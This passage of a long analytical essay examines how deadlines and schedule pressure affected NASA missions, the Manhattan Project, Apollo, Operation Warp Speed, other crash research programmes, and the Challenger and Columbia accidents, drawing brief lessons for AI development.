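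Two of the failures in 1999 were at Mars. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September because a file in its ground software did not use metric units, so the spacecraft approached the planet on the wrong path. In December the Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its landing. Its designers had not planned for it to send data in the last stage of the descent, so investigators had little evidence of what went wrong.

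The National Research Council's *Assessment of Mission Size Trade-offs for NASA's Earth and Space Science Missions* (2000) notes that the orbiter's navigation team was too small and that the mission stayed within its budget only by spending its reserve. The council thought NASA had gone too far in putting speed and cost ahead of risk and sound management, but it accepted that the policy might not have directly caused any of the failures.

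Tony Spear, who had managed Mars Pathfinder, reviewed the "faster, better, cheaper" policy for NASA. In *NASA FBC Task Final Report* (2000), he attributed most failures to poor communication and to mistakes in engineering and management. Schedule pressure could still have contributed to these problems, since people who are short of time tend to talk less and check less.

Spear also said that the early missions had mostly fitted their limits on time and money. When Pathfinder's plans did not fit, NASA let the team reduce what the mission would do. Some later missions, by contrast, had tighter limits, unstable funding and growing requirements.

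Teams on the early missions used this freedom to keep their spacecraft simple. Thomas Coughlin managed NEAR, which was ready for launch 27 months after NASA funded it and later landed on an asteroid. Ward quotes Coughlin as saying that if the team had accepted even half of the good ideas people suggested, "the spacecraft would never have been built". McCurdy found that the policy went badly when managers cut time and money faster than they cut complexity. So a fixed date is less dangerous if the team can choose to build something simpler.

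### Why the failures came late

Ward, an Air Force officer who favours the policy, argues that a flawed method would have produced failures throughout the 1990s instead of a cluster at the end. The cluster is unlikely to be chance. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 16 missions, the probability of at most one in the first ten would be under 1%. (That overstates the case a little, because people noticed the pattern before anyone chose where to divide the list.)

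But a method can become dangerous gradually. Early success may persuade managers to cut further, and the damage from skipped work can take time to show, as in the "grace period" that Repenning and Sterman describe. Goldin gave the Senate a similar explanation, saying that he had "pushed too hard" and stretched the system too thin.

Ward's better argument is that NASA should count successes per dollar instead of successes per attempt. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. Dillon and Madsen (2015), in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, examined every uncrewed NASA mission launched between 1974 and 2007 and found that the "faster, better, cheaper" ones produced more scientific papers per dollar than the others. Papers differ in importance, though, and Universe Today credits larger missions with the most comprehensive breakthroughs.

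Successes per dollar is a sensible measure for space probes, because a failed probe costs money and data but hurts nobody. It is a poor measure for the space shuttle, whose failures killed the crews of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Ward admits that low cost doesn't make up for failures when people are on board. The measure is also a poor one for a developer whose AI system could harm the public if it failed.

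### Bearden's complexity index

A simple spacecraft can safely be developed in less time than a complicated one, so schedule length alone cannot show which missions were rushed. In 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, tried to correct for complexity in a study of more than 40 missions launched in the 1990s.

Bearden ranked each spacecraft against the others on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged the ranks to give a complexity index between 0 and 1. A craft heavier than 80% of the others, with more power than 60% and a higher data rate than 40%, would average 0.6 across those three characteristics.

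He then drew curves showing the typical time and cost at each level of complexity. By his formulas, a spacecraft scoring 0.5 typically took 38 months and cost $16 million, while one scoring 0.8 took 55 months and cost $51 million (in 1997 dollars). Failed missions tended to be complex, with little time or money relative to their complexity. This suggested that a manager could use the chart to check whether a planned mission's schedule was too short.

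Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which had run several successful low-cost missions, doubted this and tried to reproduce it. Smart, Fryer and Born, in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, left out two missions for which they had no data and reduced the 21 characteristics to 14, because some measured nearly the same thing. They compared the two studies by R-squared, the share of the variation in cost or schedule that complexity accounts for:

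| | Bearden | Goddard |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and cost | 0.80 | 0.658 |
| Complexity and schedule | 0.455 | 0.070 |

In the Goddard version, complexity barely predicts how long a spacecraft took to build. The chart therefore gives no typical time for each level of complexity and can't be used to judge whether a mission was built too fast. Only half of the failed missions had a below-average cost or schedule for their complexity, about what would be expected by chance.

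Smart and colleagues also objected to the choice of missions. About half were not NASA's, and these were mostly smaller and simpler. Combining two such groups can create a correlation that exists in neither. Smart and colleagues invented an example in which complexity and cost are unrelated within each group but have a correlation of 0.95 when combined. When they removed the non-NASA missions from an approximate copy of Bearden's data, R-squared for cost fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

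Two of Goddard's own satellites show how little we can learn from the index about a single mission. TRACE, which observed the Sun, and WIRE, an infrared telescope, both scored 0.55, took 24 months and cost about the same, at $21 million and $22 million. TRACE worked for years, but WIRE failed soon after launch, when a badly designed electronics box released the telescope's cover too early and the coolant quickly ran out. According to the National Research Council, the box's design had not been peer reviewed.

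The Goddard study does not show that speed is harmless. Small changes in the data could change its result, as Smart and colleagues say of Bearden's, and Goddard had reason to defend a policy it had used successfully. Smart and colleagues' replacement model predicts success from several factors, including schedule, cost and how mature the technology is. One of the 42 missions to which it gave at least an 80% chance of success failed, as did five of the other 13. But the model had six adjustable terms and was fitted to data with only six failures, so it would probably do worse on new missions.

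### The Mars Exploration Rovers

Bearden's approach soon faced a test in 2003, when NASA was about to launch two Mars rovers, *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. On an updated chart they scored 0.81 for complexity, in the same class as Cassini. Engineers had built them in 34 months, though successful missions that complex had typically taken 80 to 90. The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reported at the time that *Aviation Week* had described the rovers as sitting "in a sea of red dots of failure".

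The rover project looked better on the chart of costs, where even a low estimate of $480 million, which left out the launch and the second rover, put it among largely successful missions. Bearden described the project as "very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately".

Both rovers landed in January 2004 and worked, as RealKM's *Management Lessons from Mars* recounts. Their success shows that a complex mission can be very fast and still succeed if it has enough money, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The rovers shared a design and a team, so they hardly count as separate tests, and one success would be unsurprising even if half of such missions failed.

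The builders of Europe's Mars Express orbiter, launched the same year, finished in four years instead of the usual six by reusing equipment and instruments. The project manager said the team had not dropped any planned tests, despite heavy pressure near the end.

### Cheap missions that run late

NASA has since returned to low-cost, risky missions, and their record helps distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of time. Koeppel (2025), in *Lower-cost space missions like NASA's ESCAPADE are starting to deliver exciting science*, looked at NASA's "class D" missions, for which it accepts the most risk. Of the 21 launched since 2009, none launched on schedule and only four stayed within budget.

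NASA's SIMPLEx programme of small planetary spacecraft has five missions. Three failed after launch because of equipment problems that Koeppel thinks a more traditional programme might have caught. A fourth is in storage. The fifth, ESCAPADE, is a pair of Mars probes that launched in November 2025 after nearly being cancelled 11 times. Its scientific data should start to arrive in 2028.

The three missions that failed did so despite delays. A late mission can still be rushed if engineers spend the extra months waiting for a rocket or solving one stubborn problem, because extra time helps only if the project can afford to use it for checks.

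## Crash programmes that met their goals and some that did not

NASA's cheap missions were short of both money and time, whereas the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo Moon programme were short mainly of time. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that each used about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Chessen and Martell were responding to a US commission that had urged Congress to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. They thought Apollo was a better model because it was public and civilian.

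Both programmes met their goals, but their managers hurried some steps far more than others.

### The Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split. A bomb still seemed doubtful, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010). The physicist Enrico Fermi saw "little likelihood" of one in 1939, and the US government initially spent $6,000 on uranium research. Opinion changed in July 1941, when a British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

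By the time the Americans began their crash programme, physicists had good reason to think that a bomb would work. But nobody knew how to make enough material for one. Uranium-235 is only one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor, and in early 1942 nobody had built a working reactor.

Most of the money therefore went on factories. According to Wellerstein, about 80% went to the production sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%.

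The Manhattan Project backed several methods at once, as Richard Nelson's argument for parallel approaches would recommend, but no single uranium method proved to be the good one, the way one of several rival prototypes might. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down. The gaseous diffusion plant had no usable barrier, the fine membrane meant to separate the two kinds of uranium. In 1944 the project turned to a third method, thermal diffusion, which officials had dismissed in 1940 but the Navy had kept developing. A contractor got 90 days to bring 2,142 separating columns into operation, while the Navy's own plant had 100 columns.

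None of the three plants alone could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in time, so engineers used the slightly enriched uranium from two of them as feed for the electromagnetic plant. The formula 1 − q^N counts only approaches that succeed outright, so it underestimates the value of parallel work when partial successes can be combined. It is less clear how often this is possible. Two half-developed vaccines, for example, cannot be combined into a working one.

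### Pilot plants and spare tubes

General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, told scientists that even wrong decisions were better than none. He froze designs before the research was finished and had full-scale uranium enrichment plants built without the small pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first.

The electromagnetic plant was built without a pilot plant, and serious faults appeared in late 1943. Vacuum tanks leaked and slid out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut down the first production unit in December, and the first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have exposed the faults, but building and running one could easily have taken longer than four months, so Groves may still have saved time.

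The plutonium work was more cautious. The chemical company DuPont, which built the Hanford reactors, wanted to build a smaller reactor and a trial separation plant at Oak Ridge first. Work at the separation plant showed that one chemical step was unsuitable, so Hanford switched to another. The small reactor's results were a more important warning.

Los Alamos had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by using a gun to fire one piece of the metal into another. Plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor turned out to contain an isotope that would start the reaction too early, melting the pieces before they met. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun. The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea at low priority. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised it around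 implosion that month, and the first test of the bomb succeeded on 16 July 1945.

Without the small reactor, Los Alamos would probably have discovered the problem only when Hanford's first plutonium arrived in February 1945. It would also have had to start work on implosion from scratch if it had not had Neddermeyer's neglected experiments to build on.

Hanford's first large reactor started on 27 September 1944, but after a few hours its power began to fall. It had stopped by the following evening, and the next morning it started again. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when uranium splits and that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep the reaction going. The physicists' original design had 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004. Loading the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

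Gosling credits DuPont's foresight and notes that some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* gives a more complicated history. The physicists had designed for 1,500 tubes because uranium was scarce, and one witness recalled that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum, a participant remembers warning the manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of its design power. The shield blocks were about to be shipped, and the managers accepted some delay to change them.

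The spare capacity was only just enough. According to Physics Today, the power became steady with about 1,950 channels in use. Spare capacity protected against the xenon problem where a pilot reactor did not, because earlier reactors had run at too little power for the xenon to show. Caution was also justified because radiation would make many parts of a running reactor impossible to reach, whereas workers could repair a leaking vacuum tank.

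### What the bomb project left behind

As precautions, the project set up a health division in 1942 and put the large reactors miles apart and away from cities. But Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction beneath a sports stand in Chicago. Arthur Compton, who headed the work there, had chosen the site without telling Groves, and a committee then took several days to conclude that the danger was small.

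Two Los Alamos physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core. Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto it in August 1945. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the core when the screwdriver slipped. In each case a brief chain reaction gave off a fatal dose of radiation. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the wartime deadline did not directly cause them. They seem more likely to have resulted from habits formed during the wartime rush. Los Alamos moved such experiments to remote control only after Slotin's death.

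Hanford's waste has lasted much longer. Separating the plutonium left highly radioactive liquid, which workers stored in underground steel-lined tanks that were meant to be temporary. The site now has 177 tanks, which have held about 56 million gallons (210 million litres) of waste, and dozens are thought to have leaked. Most of the waste dates from the Cold War, when there was time to find a better solution. As in the factories that Repenning and Sterman studied, people did not return to the postponed work once the emergency was over.

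Officials also put off thinking about how the bomb would affect international politics. Wellerstein writes that, because of haste and secrecy, they barely explored its long-term consequences. The committee meant to consider them first met in May 1945, and the United States had no coherent policy on atomic energy when the war ended.

The Manhattan Project was hurrying to build a bomb before Germany did, but *Are you really in a race?* dates Germany's decision against a bomb programme to June 1942, three months before Groves took charge and before almost all of the spending. The Allies did not learn of the decision until a scientific intelligence mission reached Europe in 1944, when the project was costing $100 million a month. The work did not slow down. The target shifted to Japan, where the two bombs killed well over 100,000 people, mostly civilians.

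*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' urgency mainly made nuclear weapons arrive earlier, perhaps by a decade. The figure of a decade is a guess, but the urgency does seem to have sped up their arrival. Better intelligence about Germany in 1942 might have changed more than any safety measure inside the project.

### Apollo and the fire of 1967

When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. But the physics was centuries old, and engineers were already developing the F-1, the engine that would lift the Moon rocket. The remaining work was engineering on a vast scale, and contractors could do much of it in parallel. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak.

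On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when fire broke out in their sealed cabin and killed all three. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. Even in good conditions, a crew needed about 90 seconds to open it.

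NASA's review board could not find the exact source of the Apollo 1 fire but considered an electrical arc most likely. It criticised the cabin's pure oxygen atmosphere, the large amount of flammable material, the vulnerable wiring and coolant pipes, and the lack of a quick way out. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel, so no emergency team was standing by.

The board also found poor workmanship and quality control, and the spacecraft had reached the launch site with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made. Such problems are to be expected in a hurried project. But the board's main criticism was that people absorbed in the difficult problems of spaceflight had neglected ordinary questions of crew safety. The test seemed routine because there was no fuel in the rocket, and more time might not have led anyone to re-examine it.

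NASA flew no crew for about 20 months. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. Uncrewed flights continued, and the first complete Moon rocket, the Saturn V, flew in November 1967. The lunar module was running late and did not carry a crew until March 1969. The halt therefore probably delayed the landing by much less than 20 months, because other necessary work continued during it.

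### Fewer test flights, but not fewer tests

Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers preferred to test a new rocket in steps, starting with a live first stage and dummy upper stages, then adding one live stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, ordered "all-up" testing instead, so the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and a spacecraft on top. Success would save the programme several flights, but after a failure engineers might struggle to tell which part had caused it.

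The first Saturn V flight went well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults through flight data and ground tests, and the third Saturn V carried the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon that December.

Apollo's all-up testing deliberately skipped steps in flight testing, though NASA still fired each stage on a ground stand before flying it. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 post, presents Apollo as proof that rigorous safety and speed go together. It describes a sequence of missions, each with its own conditions for success, and wrongly says that "No step was skipped."

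The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew complete on its first launch, but its builders never fired the whole 30-engine first stage on the ground. All four of its flights, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The Soviet Union halted crewed flights for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967, contrary to the post's claim that the Soviets failed because they did not stop after accidents. Since both countries paused, the pause cannot explain why only one of them reached the Moon. Ground testing, money and better organisation are more likely reasons.

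Kennedy's deadline may have helped Apollo reach the Moon before it lost its funding, a benefit that has little to do with engineering. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and a programme with no date might not have lasted that long.

### Operation Warp Speed

Much of the science behind the Covid-19 vaccines was older than the pandemic. After outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers learned to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, so that a vaccine could present it in the right shape. Others had worked since 2005 on getting the body to tolerate messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for building proteins. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer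 received it on 16 March.

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May. Its planners explicitly modelled it on the Manhattan Project, according to Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*. The programme backed three kinds of vaccine and two developers of each, so that a flaw in one technology would not sink them all:

| Developer | Kind of vaccine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorised in the US, December 2020 |
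| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised in the US, December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus as carrier | Authorised in February 2021, later restricted |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Harmless virus as carrier | Used widely abroad, never authorised in the US |
| Novavax | Protein | Authorised in the US, July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Delayed by a weak early result, never authorised in the US |

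Only the two mRNA vaccines were ready in 2020. They used the technology with the shortest track record, since no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use before. A cautious planner who could fund only one approach might well have chosen a different one.

Warp Speed saved time by overlapping the steps of vaccine development while keeping the checks in place. A company normally finishes its small trials before preparing a large one, and waits for the large one to succeed before mass-producing the product. Under Warp Speed, companies prepared large trials while the small ones were still running, and the government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. (Pfizer paid for its own development, but had a US order worth almost $2 billion.) If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money and throw the doses away.

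The final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines were full-sized, with more than 43,000 participants in Pfizer's and about 30,000 in Moderna's. In Pfizer's main analysis, 8 people who received the vaccine caught Covid-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo.

### Two months of follow-up

The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Extra staff could not shorten that wait, which made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. The White House objected, but the FDA published the rule on 6 October. Pfizer announced its results on 9 November and received authorisation on 11 December.

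Waiting to authorise a vaccine did harm, since Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by late November. But doses were scarce, so authorisation a few weeks sooner would have protected relatively few people at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December and reached about 3 million. Fewer people might also have agreed to be vaccinated if the public believed the vaccine had been rushed for an election.

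Several rare harms appeared later, including myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that the mRNA vaccines can cause, most often in young men after the second dose. In early US reports, the rate among boys of 16 and 17 was about one case per 10,000 second doses. Most patients recovered quickly. A trial with a thousand vaccinated teenage boys would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of including a single case, however long it followed them.

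The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly three recipients per million. US regulators paused it in April 2021 after six cases among about seven million doses. By the following spring they had confirmed nine deaths, and they then restricted its use. Monitoring after release and the availability of other vaccines protected people in this case.

Manufacturing suffered more visibly from the rush. A Baltimore factory making two of the vaccines mixed up their ingredients and ruined about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. Inspectors caught the mistake before anyone received the doses, unlike in the polio vaccine accident of 1955.

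Estimates of the deaths that Covid-19 vaccines prevented worldwide range from about 2.5 million over four years to almost 20 million in the first year. Even the lowest estimate is far larger than the known harm from the vaccines. The Warp Speed vaccines account for only part of these totals, and vaccines developed more slowly would still have saved some of the same people.

### The record of 590 medical contracts

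All three programmes are famous because they worked. US wartime research is a useful check because its archives also cover forgotten projects. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Sampat and Gross, 2021) reports that the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts worth over $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) collected the records of all 590 contracts in the office's medical branch, which cost about $400 million in today's money, and called the branch's wartime results mixed.

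Penicillin was the branch's great success. At the start of the war, nobody could make enough to treat one patient. By 1944 American firms were meeting the military's needs, and by 1945 there was some for civilians. But the firms succeeded by growing the mould in bulk, while the branch had spent considerable research money on a failed attempt to make penicillin synthetically, which it had considered the more promising route. This supports backing more than one approach rather than trusting planners to know which will work.

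The search for malaria drugs went less well. Researchers identified and synthesised more than 14,000 compounds without finding a new drug in time to help. The army relied on Atabrine, an existing drug that the researchers had shown to be safe and effective. They also identified chloroquine, which became a very important treatment just after the war. The branch and other government agencies helped develop new or improved vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases for which vaccines were developed in the 20th century.

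Soldiers clearly benefited from the wartime medical research. Among American servicemen, the ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injuries fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) credits the research with part of that fall. Older measures such as hygiene, and the antibacterial drugs of the 1930s, must also have helped.

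Many of the gains came after the deadline. In the 1950s, the kinds of drug the branch had worked on yielded between one and two more new products a year than other kinds. The wartime papers also hold up well. They were almost four times as likely to be among the most-cited 1% as other papers on the same subjects from the same years. This is quite different from the hurried protein structures, perhaps because the office recruited leading scientists and passed results between teams that would otherwise have raced each other. Citations measure a paper's influence, though, not whether it is correct.

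These comparisons contrast subjects that received money and direction with subjects that did not. Every contract was urgent, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the benefit came from urgency.

Gross and Sampat (2020) write in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that the office also "mostly had to take basic science as given". They think the Manhattan Project is a guide only to certain kinds of problem.

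### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for a concentrated effort to find a cure for cancer, like those that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Campaigners hoped to have a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years.

Nobody yet knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Scientists did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal gene in animal cells, and they did not find the first mutation of such a gene in a human tumour until 1982. Some had foreseen the difficulty. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

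A lack of basic knowledge about cancer held back progress. Doctors could judge a treatment by whether tumours shrank and patients lived, although survival took years to measure. Where a drug happened to work, they made quick progress, and by the end of the 1970s they could cure most testicular cancer. The overall US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke.

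The 1976 deadline therefore did little to bring the cure closer, though the money paid for some useful research. One large programme searched for viruses that cause human cancer and mostly failed to find them, but its work on retroviruses later helped scientists identify HIV, the virus that causes AIDS.

### The AIDS vaccine forecast

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. She was not far off, as American researchers began testing a candidate in people in 1987. People often misremember her forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine. No vaccine had been licensed 40 years after the announcement.

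HIV mutates rapidly and inserts its genes into a patient's own cells. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy. Most people recover from Covid-19, so vaccine developers knew from the start that the immune system could clear the virus.

Researchers also had no quick test of success. They did not know which immune response, if any, would show that a vaccine was protecting someone. To test an idea, they had to vaccinate thousands of people and wait years to see who became infected. In 2007 they stopped one large trial early because the vaccine did not work, and some of the vaccinated men seemed to have become more likely to catch HIV. The best result, from Thailand in 2009, was a reduction in infections of about 31%.

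HIV drugs did much better against the same virus. By the mid-1990s, doctors could measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a drug was working. From 1996, combinations of drugs cut deaths sharply in countries that could afford them. The two efforts shared much of their basic science and the same urgency, so the speed of the test probably explains a good part of the difference. The drug developers also had an easier goal, since a drug only had to suppress the virus.

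With more time, researchers have ruled out many ideas but have not yet produced a vaccine. In 2023 OpenAI likewise set a four-year goal for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, before anyone had a reliable way to test whether a solution worked.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force began work in 1946 on a bomber that could stay in the air for days on nuclear power. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, it had cost about $1 billion and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Engineers had run a jet engine on reactor heat in ground tests. They had also flown a bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board to study shielding, but the bomber was powered by ordinary engines.

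The nuclear aircraft programme had a simple test of success and 15 years to meet it, but it struggled with weight. A reactor needs thick shielding to protect the crew, and an aircraft that can lift the shielding needs a more powerful reactor, which must run very hot. Engineers lacked materials that could withstand the heat for long enough. They also had no good way to deal with the danger of a crash.

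Managers made things worse by repeatedly switching the goal between an early demonstration flight and a bomber useful in war. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it gave supporters another argument for hurrying. Meanwhile, long-range missiles and in-flight refuelling were removing the need for the aircraft.

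The Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. It relied on much the same physics as the nuclear-powered aircraft, but a submarine can carry heavier shielding. Anyone deciding whether to fund the aircraft could have learned more from a careful weight estimate than from another few years of urgent work.

### How far the choice of cases limits the comparison

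These three successes and three failures can't show how often crash programmes work, because all six were chosen for being well known. They also differ in much more than the state of knowledge. The bomb project was secret and run by a general with enormous powers, while the war on cancer had neither secrecy nor such a leader and was spread over many diseases.

Hindsight is also a problem, because after a failure it is easy to say that basic knowledge was missing. DuPont told Groves in 1942 that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. If implosion had failed in 1945, historians might now describe the plutonium bomb as a project that started before the science was ready.

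Warnings made beforehand are better evidence than judgments made in hindsight, and they support the same conclusion for the bomb and for cancer. In 1941 physicists could explain how a bomb would work and estimate how much uranium it needed, though their estimates ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms. In 1971 nobody could give a comparable account of how to cure cancer. But some experts were optimistic about both, and a government at the time would have had to decide which experts to believe.

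## Accident investigations that found schedule pressure

After a disaster, official investigators can often demand internal documents and question people under oath, powers that historians of successful projects seldom have. Investigators of two space shuttle accidents, an airliner and a polio vaccine used them to reconstruct how people under pressure made fatal decisions.

### *Challenger* and the flight rate

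The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a joint in one of the booster rockets had leaked hot gas. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

NASA had promised routine, economical spaceflight, which required frequent launches. It planned 24 flights a year by 1990 and scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission found that flying nine in 1985 had already strained NASA's staff and equipment. Many contract workers at the launch site put in 72 hours a week or more. *Challenger* needed about 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles. NASA held *Challenger*'s readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review,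 inspectors found new O-ring damage on that mission's boosters.

The flaw in the joint predated the tight launch schedule. In a 1977 test by Thiokol, which made the boosters, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol disagreed and NASA kept the joint. From 1981, inspectors sometimes found O-rings that hot gas had partly burned away, which neither organisation had expected. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. The Rogers Commission reports that managers used this tiny margin to justify further flights.

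In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work. NASA's rules required a working backup, so in March 1983 a headquarters official waived the rule, less than a week before a launch. Two shuttle officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this. In July 1985, after a main seal failed in flight, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six launches in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching *Challenger* did not know he had done so.

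### The call on the eve of launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch unless the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that a 53-degree limit might prevent NASA from launching until April. He later said he had been questioning the logic of inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight.

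Thiokol asked for a five-minute break to confer, which lasted about 30 minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided, without the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launching.

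Lund told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company tried to prove it was not ready, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." This reversal mattered because Thiokol had little data on how the rubber behaved in the cold. Boisjoly had been trying to get better data since October. If Thiokol had needed to show that the joint was safe, the lack of data would have stopped the launch.

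That burden of proof was the safeguard that failed, and nobody else was in a position to restore it. The Rogers Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials above them that Thiokol had objected.

There was also a mistake in how people on the call used the evidence. Someone pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold did not seem to explain the damage. This is persuasive if one looks only at flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F. After the accident, the Rogers Commission plotted the undamaged flights too. Its records for joints of the type that failed give these totals:

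| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage to an O-ring |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. NASA had begun testing the seals at a higher pressure, which may also have caused damage, but even among the 15 flights after that change, the chance is only about 1%. The engineers had an afternoon and an evening to prepare their charts. An extra day might have given someone time to add the undamaged flights.

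The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, despite rumours that officials wanted the crew in orbit for the president's State of the Union address.

### *Columbia* and a date with no physical basis

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing.

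NASA was then trying to launch Node 2, a connecting section for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station had run billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of whether NASA could keep a promise. To meet the date, NASA needed about ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the requirement "artificial", since nothing about the station or the shuttle made that day necessary.

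In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. Managers had classified earlier foam losses from that spot as anomalies, which required engineers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. This time they only ordered a study, and they let its due date slip until after two more launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the Node 2 goal had encouraged managers to keep flying.

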